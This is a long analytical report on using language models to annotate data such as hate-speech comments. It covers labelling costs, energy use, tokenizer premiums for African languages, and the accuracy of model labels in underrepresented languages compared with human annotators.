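Giving models a clearer definition of hate speech has had mixed results. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to their prompt. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither fall was significant, but the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 4 points, so their conclusion that the definition doesn't help is too strong. The definition also did harm. It doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed more hate against them after it was added,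 with explanations that sometimes cited the omission. A team labelling the refugee thread should therefore name refugees and immigrants in its guideline.

### Reviewers from the affected community

The value of samples drawn within each group depends on who labels them. When labelling joy, anger and disgust, the best-performing models in the study by Dorn and colleagues agreed more with annotators who did not speak African American English than with those who did. A team that asked only non-speakers to check the labels would therefore have overestimated the models' accuracy. Speakers of the dialect also agreed with each other more about anger (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the others), which suggests that their labels reflected something real in the texts. But there were only three of them, so this may not hold for other speakers.

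Prompting a model to adopt a persona costs less than hiring a human reviewer. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that models identified hate speech more accurately when given the persona of someone in the targeted group than when given an outsider's persona. However, personas often fail to reproduce the group's actual views, so they cannot replace reviewers from that group.

Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could replace human annotators in a related task, building tests for bias in language models from surveys of LGBTQ+ and Jewish people. Annotators, ideally from the same communities, read the survey answers and extract stereotypes, such as "are greedy", which then go into test sentences. The researchers tried GPT-3.5 because this work is expensive and reading about hatred of one's own community for hours is distressing.

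In the LGBTQ+ survey, 5.4% of the phrases matched exactly, and in the Jewish survey 18.1% did. Exact matching is a harsh measure, because two people would often choose different words, and the researchers expected low scores. But they had also made the task easier by running the model once for each phrase a person had found, a number nobody would know in advance in a real project. They then read all the model's phrases, checking for stereotypes it had reversed or made up, and judged the quality too poor to use.

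A current model would probably extract the phrases much better. To confirm this, the team would again need community members to read at least a sample of the answers, because an outsider may not notice when a phrase gets a stereotype wrong. A model could still spare community members much of the distressing reading if they checked a few hundred answers instead of all of them.

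## What model labelling costs in money, computing and energy

Model labels are cheap, but checking them takes people, and in most projects the people cost more than the model. In the TikTok study, the gold set alone raised the cost of the model-labelled project from a tenth of the human price to at least a third. A team can estimate its own costs in advance with a simple sum:

total = labelling + prompt development + gold set + human review

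labelling = items × runs × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

### Labelling 100,000 comments

Suppose the team has 100,000 comments like those under the refugee story, each 40 tokens long, and sends each one with 600 tokens of instructions. The model then reads 64 million tokens. If it labels each comment with a 10-token answer, it writes 1 million tokens. Reasoning for about 1,000 tokens before each answer adds about 100 million more. Google bills this reasoning as output, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens.

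The table uses list prices from late 2026 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, including the 50% discount for work that doesn't need an immediate answer.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $3 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $69 | $564 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $276 | $2,256 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same standard rates as Anthropic for small and mid-sized models. Among the Claude models, the choice of model changes the price by a factor of 80, and reasoning changes it by a factor of eight.

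When answers are short, nearly all the money goes on reading the same instructions 100,000 times. Caching can reduce this cost because the service stores the instructions and charges less to reuse them. It helps most with long guidelines, and services often don't cache very short prompts. With 5,000 tokens of rules and examples, reading the instructions with Sonnet would cost $500 at the discounted rate, but about $25 if the stored copy could be reused every time.

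The rest of the cost depends on how much human work the team wants. Suppose a researcher paid $40 an hour spends 20 hours on the guideline and the prompt, and tries 20 versions on 500 comments each. Suppose the team also buys a gold set of 1,200 comments and has crowd workers review the 5,000 least certain labels, paying the TikTok study's rate of 5.1 cents per judgement for both.

| Cost with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Short answers | Long reasoning |
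|---|---|---|
| Labelling the comments once | $69 | $564 |
| Running the prompt tests | $7 | $56 |
| Researcher's time | $800 | $800 |
| Gold set | $222 | $222 |
| Human review | $255 | $255 |
| Total | $1,353 | $1,897 |

The model accounts for 6% of the cost with short answers and a third with long reasoning. It would cost more than the human annotators only if the most expensive model were used with long reasoning, when its share would be about two thirds. Using expert annotators would increase the human share of the cost, since a gold set can cost thousands of dollars in staff time.

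Ten runs of Sonnet with reasoning would cost $5,640, and Cook and Song found that repeated sampling was the weakest confidence signal they tested. The team would probably do better to spend that money on more human labels.

Reasoning may not be worth the extra cost. When Hakimi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 with reasoning, its labels matched the gold set on 80.3% of comments, compared with 78.9% without. Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels differed by at most 0.008 in macro-F1, with the reasoning labels giving higher scores on two encoders and lower scores on the other two. Other tasks may benefit more, but a team can test this on a few hundred gold comments before paying eight times as much to label the whole dataset.

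### Paying a service or running an open model

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model such as Qwen3.5 and run it without paying for tokens. The cost then depends on GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run. Hakimi and colleagues used four Nvidia A100 processors, which they could have rented for $2.79 per GPU-hour. Labelling their 25,974 comments took 26 GPU-hours with reasoning and 2.5 without.

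Scaled up to 100,000 comments, the costs look like this:

| Option | GPU-hours | Cost | Labels matching the gold set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with reasoning, rented processors | 100 | $279 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 without reasoning, rented processors | 10 | $27 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, paid service | not public | $108 | 84% |

Without reasoning, the open model costs a quarter as much as GPT-5.2, but two hours of a researcher's time spent setting it up would use up the saving. Paid services have also become cheaper since then. GPT-5.2 read about 310 tokens per comment and wrote about 80, including a one-sentence reason for each of its two answers. At Claude Haiku 5.5's discounted rates, that many tokens for 100,000 comments would cost about $4, less than renting processors for Qwen3.5. (Haiku's accuracy on these comments is unknown.)

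Saving money is rarely a good reason to run a model locally, unless the team already owns the processors and pays only for electricity. Privacy and reproducibility are better reasons. Sensitive texts stay on the team's own machines, and the team can rerun a downloaded model for as long as it keeps the files. By contrast, OpenAI already lists GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as deprecated.

### When a small classifier saves money

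A team can have the large model label only a sample, then train a small classifier on those labels to do the rest at far lower cost. Two of the encoders in the TikTok study have 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Qwen3.5 uses about 10 billion for each token. The classifier also reads only the 40-token comment, without the 600 tokens of instructions that the large model needs. Together, these differences reduce the computing per comment more than a thousandfold.

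Training is cheap too. Hakimi and colleagues trained 160 classifiers on model labels for the whole pool in 83 GPU-hours, or about half an hour each. The main extra expense is the time of someone who knows how to train and test a classifier. If that takes ten hours at $40 and the sample has 25,000 comments, the classifier starts to save money at these dataset sizes:

| Large model | Comments needed before a classifier is cheaper |
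|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, short answers | about 12 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, short answers | about 600,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, long reasoning | about 100,000 |

For the 100,000 refugee comments, the team might as well let the large model label everything, unless it needs long reasoning. On a platform that receives millions of comments a day, the savings from using the classifier cover the cost of building it almost at once, and it also answers faster. But if the team changes its definition of hate speech, it has to label a new sample and retrain the classifier, whereas with a large model it only has to edit the prompt.

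### Electricity

GPU-hours also give a rough estimate of energy use. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so the 100 GPU-hours needed to label 100,000 comments with reasoning use at most 40 kilowatt-hours, or 0.4 watt-hours per comment. Labelling them without reasoning uses about 4 kilowatt-hours, or 0.04 watt-hours per comment.

These figures leave out the computers around the processors, the cooling and any idle machines. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours including these overheads, but only 0.10 counting just the active chips. At the higher figure, 100,000 prompts would use 24 kilowatt-hours, though labelling prompts can be much longer or shorter than chat prompts. If the overheads for Qwen3.5 were as large as Google's, the job with reasoning could use nearly 100 kilowatt-hours, or about $15 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

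Human annotators also use electricity. The crowd workers in the TikTok study spent about 11.5 seconds on each judgement, so labelling 100,000 comments once would take about 320 hours. A 50-watt laptop would use 16 kilowatt-hours in that time. That is more than Qwen3.5's processors used without reasoning, but less than they used with it. Energy is therefore a weak argument for or against model labelling for a job of this size.

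None of these estimates includes the energy used to train the large model or make the chips, and there is no agreed way to divide that energy among the model's users. They also leave out the project's own experiments, which can take more GPU time than the labelling. Hakimi and colleagues used about 31 GPU-hours for filtering and for labelling with Qwen3.5, but 245 GPU-hours on smaller processors to train the 1,360 classifiers they compared.

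### How quickly prices fall

Any price in this section will soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games for the research group Epoch AI. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

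The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and the fall slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. A team that needs only an older model's level of quality should therefore expect smaller savings than at the headline rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these estimates comes from labelling tasks.

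The prices of individual models change less smoothly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. By late 2026, that model's successor cost half as much or less. Google, however, has announced that it will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 per million tokens read and from $3.75 to $7.50 per million written.

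Waiting for lower prices makes little sense for a project like the one above. If prices fell 13-fold, the cost of Sonnet's short answers and prompt tests would drop from $76 to $6, but the cost of the whole project would fall only from $1,353 to $1,283, because the people would cost the same.

### The token premium

The calculations so far assume that a comment has 40 tokens, which is reasonable for a short comment in English. The same comment can need several times as many in another language. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary learned from a collection of text. It can often represent a common English word as one token, but if a language was rare in the collection, it breaks that language's words into many fragments, sometimes single bytes. The token premium is the ratio of the number of tokens a language needs to the number English needs for the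 same meaning.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the premium with 11 tokenizers on professionally translated sentences. Every African language tested needed more tokens per word than English with every tokenizer. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88. The highest premiums were for text in non-Latin scripts, such as Ethiopic, which is used for Amharic, and N'Ko, which is used in West Africa.

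| Language or script | Premium with GPT-5's tokenizer | Premium with Gemma 4's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.73 |

For Amharic, Gemma 4's tokenizer needs a third as many tokens as GPT-5's, so the premium depends on the developer's choices as well as on the language. For N'Ko, switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 barely lowers the premium. The study's best tokenizer for N'Ko, Qwen 3's, still has a premium of about 6.

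Somide calculates these figures by dividing a language's tokens per word by English's, then treats the result as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. That is correct only if a translation has as many words as the original, and many languages use one word where English uses several. If an Amharic translation had a quarter fewer words than the English text, for example, its real premium would be 5.5, not 7.4. For a language that uses more words than English, the real premium would be higher than reported. A team can avoid the problem by comparing the total number of tokens in a few hundred English sentences with the total in their translations.

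If the instructions stay in English, even a premium of 7.4 applies only to the comment, so labelling short comments costs much less than 7.4 times as much. A prompt with 600 tokens of instructions and a 40-token comment grows from 640 tokens to 600 + 40 × 7.4 = 896, which is 1.4 times as long. With Sonnet and short answers in English, labelling 100,000 comments would cost about $95 instead of $69.

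The prompt grows more when the text being labelled makes up more of it. With an article that takes 2,000 tokens in English, the whole prompt would be 5.9 times as long if the article were in Amharic. Translating the instructions into Amharic too would apply the full token premium to everything the model reads. If the model has to copy the text into its answer, as when it marks names in a sentence, the team pays for the extra tokens again at the higher output price.

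A language's premium is a poor guide to how well a model understands it. Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). Wolof has a premium of only 1.52, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic. A team labelling Wolof comments would therefore pay little but probably get poor labels.

### What annotators gain and lose

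Much of the money that model labelling saves would otherwise have gone to annotators. At the TikTok workers' pace, people would need about 330 hours to label 100,000 comments and build the gold set. If a model labels the comments, building the gold set and doing the 5,000 reviews takes them about 30 hours. They spend about 300 fewer hours reading comments that are often abusive, but lose about £2,700 (roughly $3,600) in pay at the study's rate of £9 an hour.

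There is a strong case for reducing annotators' exposure to distressing content. Hakimi and colleagues point to a 2021 study of content moderators' psychological well-being, and Felkner and colleagues tried to replace annotators with a model partly because of the annotators' distress. Many annotators also lack support. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, only 23% had health insurance from their employer. These findings are evidence that the work can harm annotators, but they don't show that model labelling has improved anyone's health.

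The hours of labelling left to people may also be harder. A random sample of comments contains few hateful ones, so teams often add more to their gold sets. Going by a model's labels, Hakimi and colleagues aimed for 40% hostile comments in the sample they gave to people, compared with 30% in the pool. Reviewing only the comments that are difficult for a model to label might be equally unpleasant.

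The evidence on lost income is less direct. The workers in the survey earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. That last figure measures workers' expectations rather than actual job losses, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

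The 300 hours probably also overstate the loss. Few research teams would have paid people $5,100 to label 100,000 comments, and many would have settled for 5,000 comments or dropped the project. But annotators can lose income without losing their jobs. Two thirds of the surveyed workers already spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. If models take over some of the tasks, the first effect on these workers may be more unpaid waiting.

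## Where model labels fail in underrepresented languages

For a team labelling comments in Wolof or Amharic, wrong labels are a bigger worry than the price of extra tokens. The error rate depends on the task. Large models sort Swahili texts by topic almost as well as English ones, but they do much worse than small specialised programs at identifying a text's language or marking its grammar.

### Topics, intents and inferences

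Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compiled test results to decide which African languages future safety tests should include. Two of the stronger models scored as follows in English and, on average, in 14 African languages:

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
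| Recognising what a user wants | 88% | 84% | 88% | 83% |
| Sorting texts by topic | 90% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89% | 68% | 87% | 67% |

In topic classification, Gemini's results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic were comparable to its results in English, while its results in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo were the worst. Topics are probably easy to label because a few familiar words, such as the name of a football club, can identify them. In other tasks, a single negation or verb ending can determine whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a text attacks refugees or complains about someone else's attack on them.

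The topic test also overstates the models' ability. Its texts are professional translations of clean, edited prose, which is very different from comment threads, and its 14 languages are better resourced than most. On a test with many more languages, three models averaged between 60% and 75% for African languages, compared with 85% to 88% for those of western, northern and southern Europe.

These models are no longer current, and the gap has been closing. Google's open model Gemma 2 recognised users' intents 31% of the time in African languages. Gemma 3, a later model of the same size, did so 55% of the time, although its English score was slightly lower than Gemma 2's.

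### Naming the language

A team that wants to label Wolof comments first has to find them, usually with a language-identification program. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models with GlotLID, a small program that only identifies languages, on six pooled test collections. *AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) tested newer models on 640 African languages. Both studies used macro-F1, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

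| Study | Languages | Large language models | GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz Suarez and colleagues | 76 widely supported languages | GPT-5: 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Ortiz Suarez and colleagues | African languages | GPT-5: 66.6 | 90.6 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 640 African languages | Claude Opus 4.7: 47.4; GPT-5.4-mini: 45.3 | 69.1 |

GlotLID had some advantage on the pooled tests because they include Bibles, and it was trained mainly on Bible translations for many smaller languages. On the web pages that volunteers labelled for CommonLID, it averaged only 68.6 across the languages it covers. But GlotLID's advantage can't explain why GPT-5's own score drops by 25 points between the first two rows.

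Kwon and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. One scored 97.7 on their test, but this figure is optimistic because the test and training texts come from the same dataset. Their best version scored 77.9 on texts about human rights in 117 languages.

A model that scores poorly on language identification may still understand the text. Even specialised programs often confuse closely related languages, such as Kinyarwanda and Rundi, and a model might label a comment correctly without identifying which of the two it is in. Still, a team should use a program like GlotLID to find comments in the target language, even if a large language model then labels them.

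### Marking grammar

For *AfriSUD*, Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. They recorded each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and how the two are related. In "The children ate rice", for example, "rice" depends on "ate" as its object.

In four languages, two people had independently marked enough sentences to measure their agreement. The table shows how often they agreed on both the link and the relation, and how often each system got both right. The researchers gave the two large models five worked examples, and trained Stanza, a small parser, on 70% of the sentences in each language, or roughly 300 to 1,000.

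| Language | Agreement between two native speakers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Small trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runyankore | 94.7% | 69.6% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Efik | 86.1% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 58.3% |
| Yoruba | 79.8% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Kinyarwanda | 76.0% | 50.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

The gap between models and people is larger than it looks. The models' scores measure agreement with the final labels, which the annotators settled together, while the first column measures agreement between two annotators before any discussion. The two Yoruba annotators agreed on about 80% of words. If the team kept those labels and sided with each annotator equally often on the rest, each annotator would match the final labels on about 90% of words.

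Across all nine languages, Gemini averaged 59.2%, GPT-5.2 52.5% and the parser 77.5%. The large models did much better on parts of speech alone, at 86.7% and 83.8%.

GPT-5.2 averaged 16.5% on links and relations without any examples, and gained 36 points when given five example sentences. Five sentences can't teach a model a language, so much of the gain probably came from learning how this labeling scheme works. The instructions that Buzaaba and colleagues published don't list the permitted relations, and the language teams sometimes used the relations differently. A model can therefore understand a sentence and still label it wrongly.

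### Hate speech in Marathi and Bangla

*On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of model labels in an Indian language. It compares GPT-4o with classifiers trained on 12,000 to 30,000 labelled Marathi texts for the tasks below.

| Marathi task | GPT-4o, with examples | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 82% | 80% |
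| Hateful or not | 82% | 91% |
| Hateful, offensive, profane or none | 60% | 73% |
| Subject of a news article | 81% | 96% |

The classifiers had learned each dataset's conventions from thousands of examples, which would have helped them in English too. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and later OpenAI models have done better on the African tests. GPT-5 scored 66.6 on identifying African languages, compared with 57.3 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the grammatical links and relations right, compared with 37%. The Marathi gaps have probably shrunk too, so a team should rerun the comparison before relying on it.

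Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, looked at whether models label hate speech consistently as well as accurately. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students chose one of six labels for each comment (not hateful, offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful or propaganda), and the majority choice became the final label.

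Seventeen models then labelled the comments. The prompt specified the annotator's identity, and the researchers changed only that, for example from "Female" to "Not Female" or from "Journalist" to "Not Journalist". The table gives the range over 11 such pairs for eight of the models.

| Model | Kappa with the students' labels | Labels that changed with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.02–0.10 | 1–9% |
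| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.11–0.17 | 1–5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.67–0.70 | 1–8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.70–0.75 | 2–5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.74–0.77 | 2–9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.61–0.72 | 4–7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59–0.70 | 4–21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17–0.24 | 11–31% |

Across all the models and pairs, between 0.64% and 31.45% of labels changed. The smallest Llama had the lowest rate, but its labels matched the students' barely more often than chance, so its stability is little evidence that it labels well.

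Some of the changes may have little to do with identity. The two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed between 11% and 14% of their labels for every pair of personas, which suggests that almost any rewording would have had the same effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed 21% of its labels when the persona switched between "Female" and "Not Female", but only 4% to 7% for the other pairs, so gender probably influenced it. Persona prompts shift labels in English too, so the problem isn't limited to Bangla.

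Larger models weren't consistently better. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the students more closely than o1 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Hasan and colleagues estimate have about 200 billion each. These models come from different companies, though, so differences in training could also explain the result. Within a family, the benefit of size varied. The 70-billion version of DeepSeek's R1 Distill had an average kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.44 for the 8-billion version, but Mixtral was barely better than the much smaller Mistral.

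F1 was much lower than kappa, at between 0.4 and 0.5 for most models, probably because F1 gives rare labels as much weight as "not hateful", which covers half the comments. Overlapping labels also lowered the scores. When the researchers gave small models fewer labels to choose from, F1 rose, especially when they dropped "offensive".

The models' explanations did not show whether their labels were right. Many explanations closely resembled the students' reasons even when the label was wrong, although almost everything scored high on the similarity measures. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more accurate and stable. A team can easily check stability by changing an irrelevant word in its prompt and counting how many labels change.

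### Little text to learn from

The tests in Marathi and Bangla, and the grammar tests in African languages, had no English version, so some of the errors may come from the task rather than the language. The possible causes also tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate. A shortage of training text is the best-supported cause.

Less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text for training models, are in African languages. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of text in 14 languages with GPT-4o's scores in those languages relative to English. Languages with more text tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. With only 14 languages, the true correlations could be roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for topic classification and 0.2 to 0.9 for translation. Languages with more web text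 also tend to have more labelled data and more attention from developers, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

The kind of text also matters. Religious writing, mostly Bible translations, makes up 73% of the African sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of those used to train AfroLID, a similar program. A language model trained on a language mainly through the Bible will have had few football reports or online arguments in that language to learn from.

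The shortage also sustains itself, because developers use language-identification programs to collect training text, and such text remains scarce in languages the programs can't recognise. Some of CommonLID's volunteers could label very little because existing programs had found too few pages in their language.

### Words cut into fragments

A tokenizer may split a word at points that don't match the boundaries between its meaningful parts. In Efik, *emetem* ("you had cooked it") consists of *e-* (you), *-me-* (past) and *-tem* (cook), but a tokenizer could split it into "em", "ete" and "m". The model then has to infer the word's meaning from fragments that have no meaning on their own.

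Tokenizer fragmentation could plausibly reduce accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Azime and colleagues suggest that fragmentation explains why Gemini did well on Amharic topics but much worse when translating into Amharic. They didn't test this, and Somide found almost no link between the token premium and accuracy. A proper test would be to train the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers.

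Even if the explanation is right, fragmentation may do less harm to labelling than to translation. The model has to write every fragment in the right order to translate, but it only has to read the fragments to label a comment, and it can answer in English.

### Unfamiliar grammar

Many West African languages string verbs together to describe a single event, roughly as in "take knife cut bread". AfriSUD has a grammatical relation for these serial verbs and another, found mostly in Kinyarwanda, for possessives. When given no examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro never labelled either relation correctly, although it linked the right words in 46% of the serial-verb cases and 65% of the possessive ones. It usually chose a more general relation, such as object or modifier.

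The zeros partly reflect the instructions, since a model can hardly use a label that they don't mention. But even with five example sentences, which would contain about eight possessives on average, Gemini labeled only 7.5% of Kinyarwanda possessives correctly.

Chains of auxiliary verbs are better evidence that Gemini has difficulty with the grammar itself. In Naija, an English-based creole spoken in Nigeria, a verb can follow several auxiliaries, as in *don … dey … fit … go*. Each word should depend on the one before it, but Gemini often attached them all to the same word. Across all nine languages, it linked auxiliaries correctly only 39% of the time.

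Distance from English doesn't predict the overall scores, however. Given five examples, Gemini got 77% of links and relations right in Wolof and 62% in Naija, which takes much of its vocabulary from English. An existing public collection of annotated Wolof sentences may have helped, but Naija had a public collection too.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple found the clearest failure on dialect when they compared models with people as judges of machine translation. One set of translations was meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. The human raters did this consistently, with an alpha above 0.90, but the models gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety because they were otherwise accurate.

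Agreement between models and people was therefore below zero, which is worse than chance. Either the models failed to identify the variety, or they identified it but didn't apply the rule. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a team could do so by prompting the model to name the variety before it gives a score.

People also find these boundaries difficult. In CommonLID, volunteers gave conflicting language labels to 2,137 of the 67,625 lines that more than one person had labelled. More than half of the conflicts were between different labels for Arabic. In some of these, the volunteers disagreed only about how specific to be, with one choosing "Arabic" and another "Modern Standard Arabic".

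Less evidence exists on comments that mix languages, partly because the tests barely account for them. Kwon and colleagues allow one language per text, so a comment that starts in Swahili and ends in English has no fully correct answer. When neither language dominated a line, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept a copy of it under each language. A program that can return only one label will get at least one of those copies wrong.

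### Missing cultural knowledge

An English-language model's training data probably contains "There goes the neighbourhood" thousands of times, including in articles that explain why the phrase can be racist. The data may include the Bangla equivalent a few times, and never with an explanation.

In one comment in the Bangla dataset, someone demands that a man called Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB. To judge the comment, a reader should know that the BCB is the Bangladesh Cricket Board and that beating someone with shoes is a stock insult in South Asia. The students labelled it "violence", but "offensive" would also have been reasonable. If a model chose "offensive", it would be hard to tell whether it had correctly treated the phrase as an idiom or failed to detect a threat.

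For nine of the 17 models, switching between "Politician" and "Not Politician" changed more labels than any other switch. Hasan and colleagues suspect that the models' knowledge of politics was out of date, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the prompt included only the fact that the annotator was a politician, which doesn't depend on who is in office. GPT-4 also did poorly on English tasks that required cultural knowledge, so this weakness may be more common in underrepresented languages but not unique to them.

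### When the human labels are unreliable

All of these comparisons depend on the human labels being good. Almaghout and colleagues tested this by having two professionals independently mark errors in each translated passage, across 70 language pairs. They then used the errors to calculate a quality score for each passage. Average agreement, measured by alpha, was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, both between people and between people and the four models. The researchers caution that 0.667 may be too strict for a task this difficult.

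For language pairs without English, three of the four models agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other. This was mainly because people agreed with each other less on these pairs than on pairs that included English.

A second dataset, with simpler instructions, covered 44 combinations of language pair and text type, across 14 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly less in 20. Nearly all the scores for agreement between people were again below 0.667. For translations into Maasai, agreement was very low whoever did the rating.

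As with the alt-test, a model's agreement with people who barely agree with each other proves little. The table compares careful and careless annotators on a task with two equally common labels, assuming that people and models make mistakes independently.

| Each annotator is right on | Two annotators agree on | A model that is right on 70% agrees with an annotator on | A perfect model agrees with an annotator on |
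|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of items | 90.5% | 68% | 95% |
| 70% of items | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The mediocre model is clearly worse than the careful annotators. But it agrees with the careless ones exactly as often as they agree with each other, even though it gets nearly a third of the items wrong. The careless annotators also make it hard to recognise a good model, because agreement with them ranges only from 50% for a coin toss to 70% for a perfect model.

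Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to find faulty human ratings. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human ratings agreed about as often as expected by chance, or less often. Gemini agreed with one round much more than with the other. This is a good reason to recheck both rounds, but it doesn't show which one is wrong, because the raters who agreed with Gemini may have made the same mistakes it did. For example, if the Egyptian Arabic raters had overlooked the wrong variety of Arabic, as the models did, their agreement with the models would have been much higher and most of the scores would have been wrong.

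## Combining models with speakers and linguists of underrepresented languages

More careful human labels would settle many of these doubts, but for some languages a team will struggle to find even one person who can provide them. Suppose a team uses a model to label comments in Wolof, and the one Wolof speaker it knows has time to check 50 of the labels. If five are wrong, the model's true error rate could be from about 3% to 22%. If the speaker could check 500 labels and found 50 errors, the range would be about 7% to 13%. A team that can find fewer speakers will therefore be more tempted to use model labels, even though it will have more trouble finding their errors.

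### Marking names in Bambara

Kholodna, Julka and colleagues (2024) report the best-known positive result in *LLMs in the Loop*. They used MasakhaNER 2.0, a collection of sentences in 20 African languages in which human annotators had marked dates and the names of people, places and organisations. They trained a small classifier by active learning, starting with human labels for 5% of the Bambara sentences. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo labelled another 5%, the sentences the classifier was least certain about.

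A classifier trained on all the human labels was 82% accurate on the words that make up names and dates. When people labeled the sentences it selected, active learning matched that accuracy using 20% of the data. With GPT-4-Turbo's labels, the classifier reached 76% using 30% of the data. The results for isiZulu were similar.

For a language that has no such classifier, 76% is a respectable start. GPT-4-Turbo probably hadn't memorised the answers. When Kholodna and colleagues asked it which dataset a sentence came from, it was right for 4% of sentences from MasakhaNER, compared with 94% of those from a well-known English collection. GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and Claude 3 Opus did better in a small test at the time, so the gap between human and model labels has probably narrowed.

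The result with human labels may be more useful, because it suggests that speakers need to label only a fifth of the sentences. But Kholodna and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so a random fifth might have done nearly as well.

### How much cheaper the model was

Kholodna and colleagues estimate that the model's labels were at least 42 times cheaper than human ones. This compares three people labelling every Bambara training sentence, for $700.50, with the model labelling 30% of them, for about $16.50. Other comparisons give much smaller ratios:

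| What people label | Cost | Multiple of the model's $16.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences, three annotators | $700.50 | 42 |
| 30% of sentences, three annotators | $210 | 13 |
| 20% of sentences, three annotators | $140 | 8 |
| 30% of sentences, one annotator | $70 | 4 |

The third row is the cheapest option that reached the full 82%. The last row is closest to what the model did, which was to label each sentence once. One annotator would probably have done almost as well as three, since the Bambara annotators agreed nearly perfectly (a kappa of 0.98). The model's costs also exclude the human labels for the test set and for the first 5% of sentences. The latter would cost between $12 and $35 at the same rates.

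Model prices have fallen a lot since 2024, so all four ratios would be larger today. But even if the model's labels were free, replacing all three annotators would save only about $700 for Bambara and $880 for isiZulu. Finding three people who read Bambara well and are willing to label thousands of sentences is probably harder than raising the money to pay them.

### Why a model's repeated answers are not agreement

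To choose a model, Kholodna and colleagues had several candidates label the same 50 sentences ten times and calculated Fleiss' kappa across the runs. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.979 in isiZulu, compared with 0.953 between human annotators. The researchers concluded that models can equal or surpass people on this measure.

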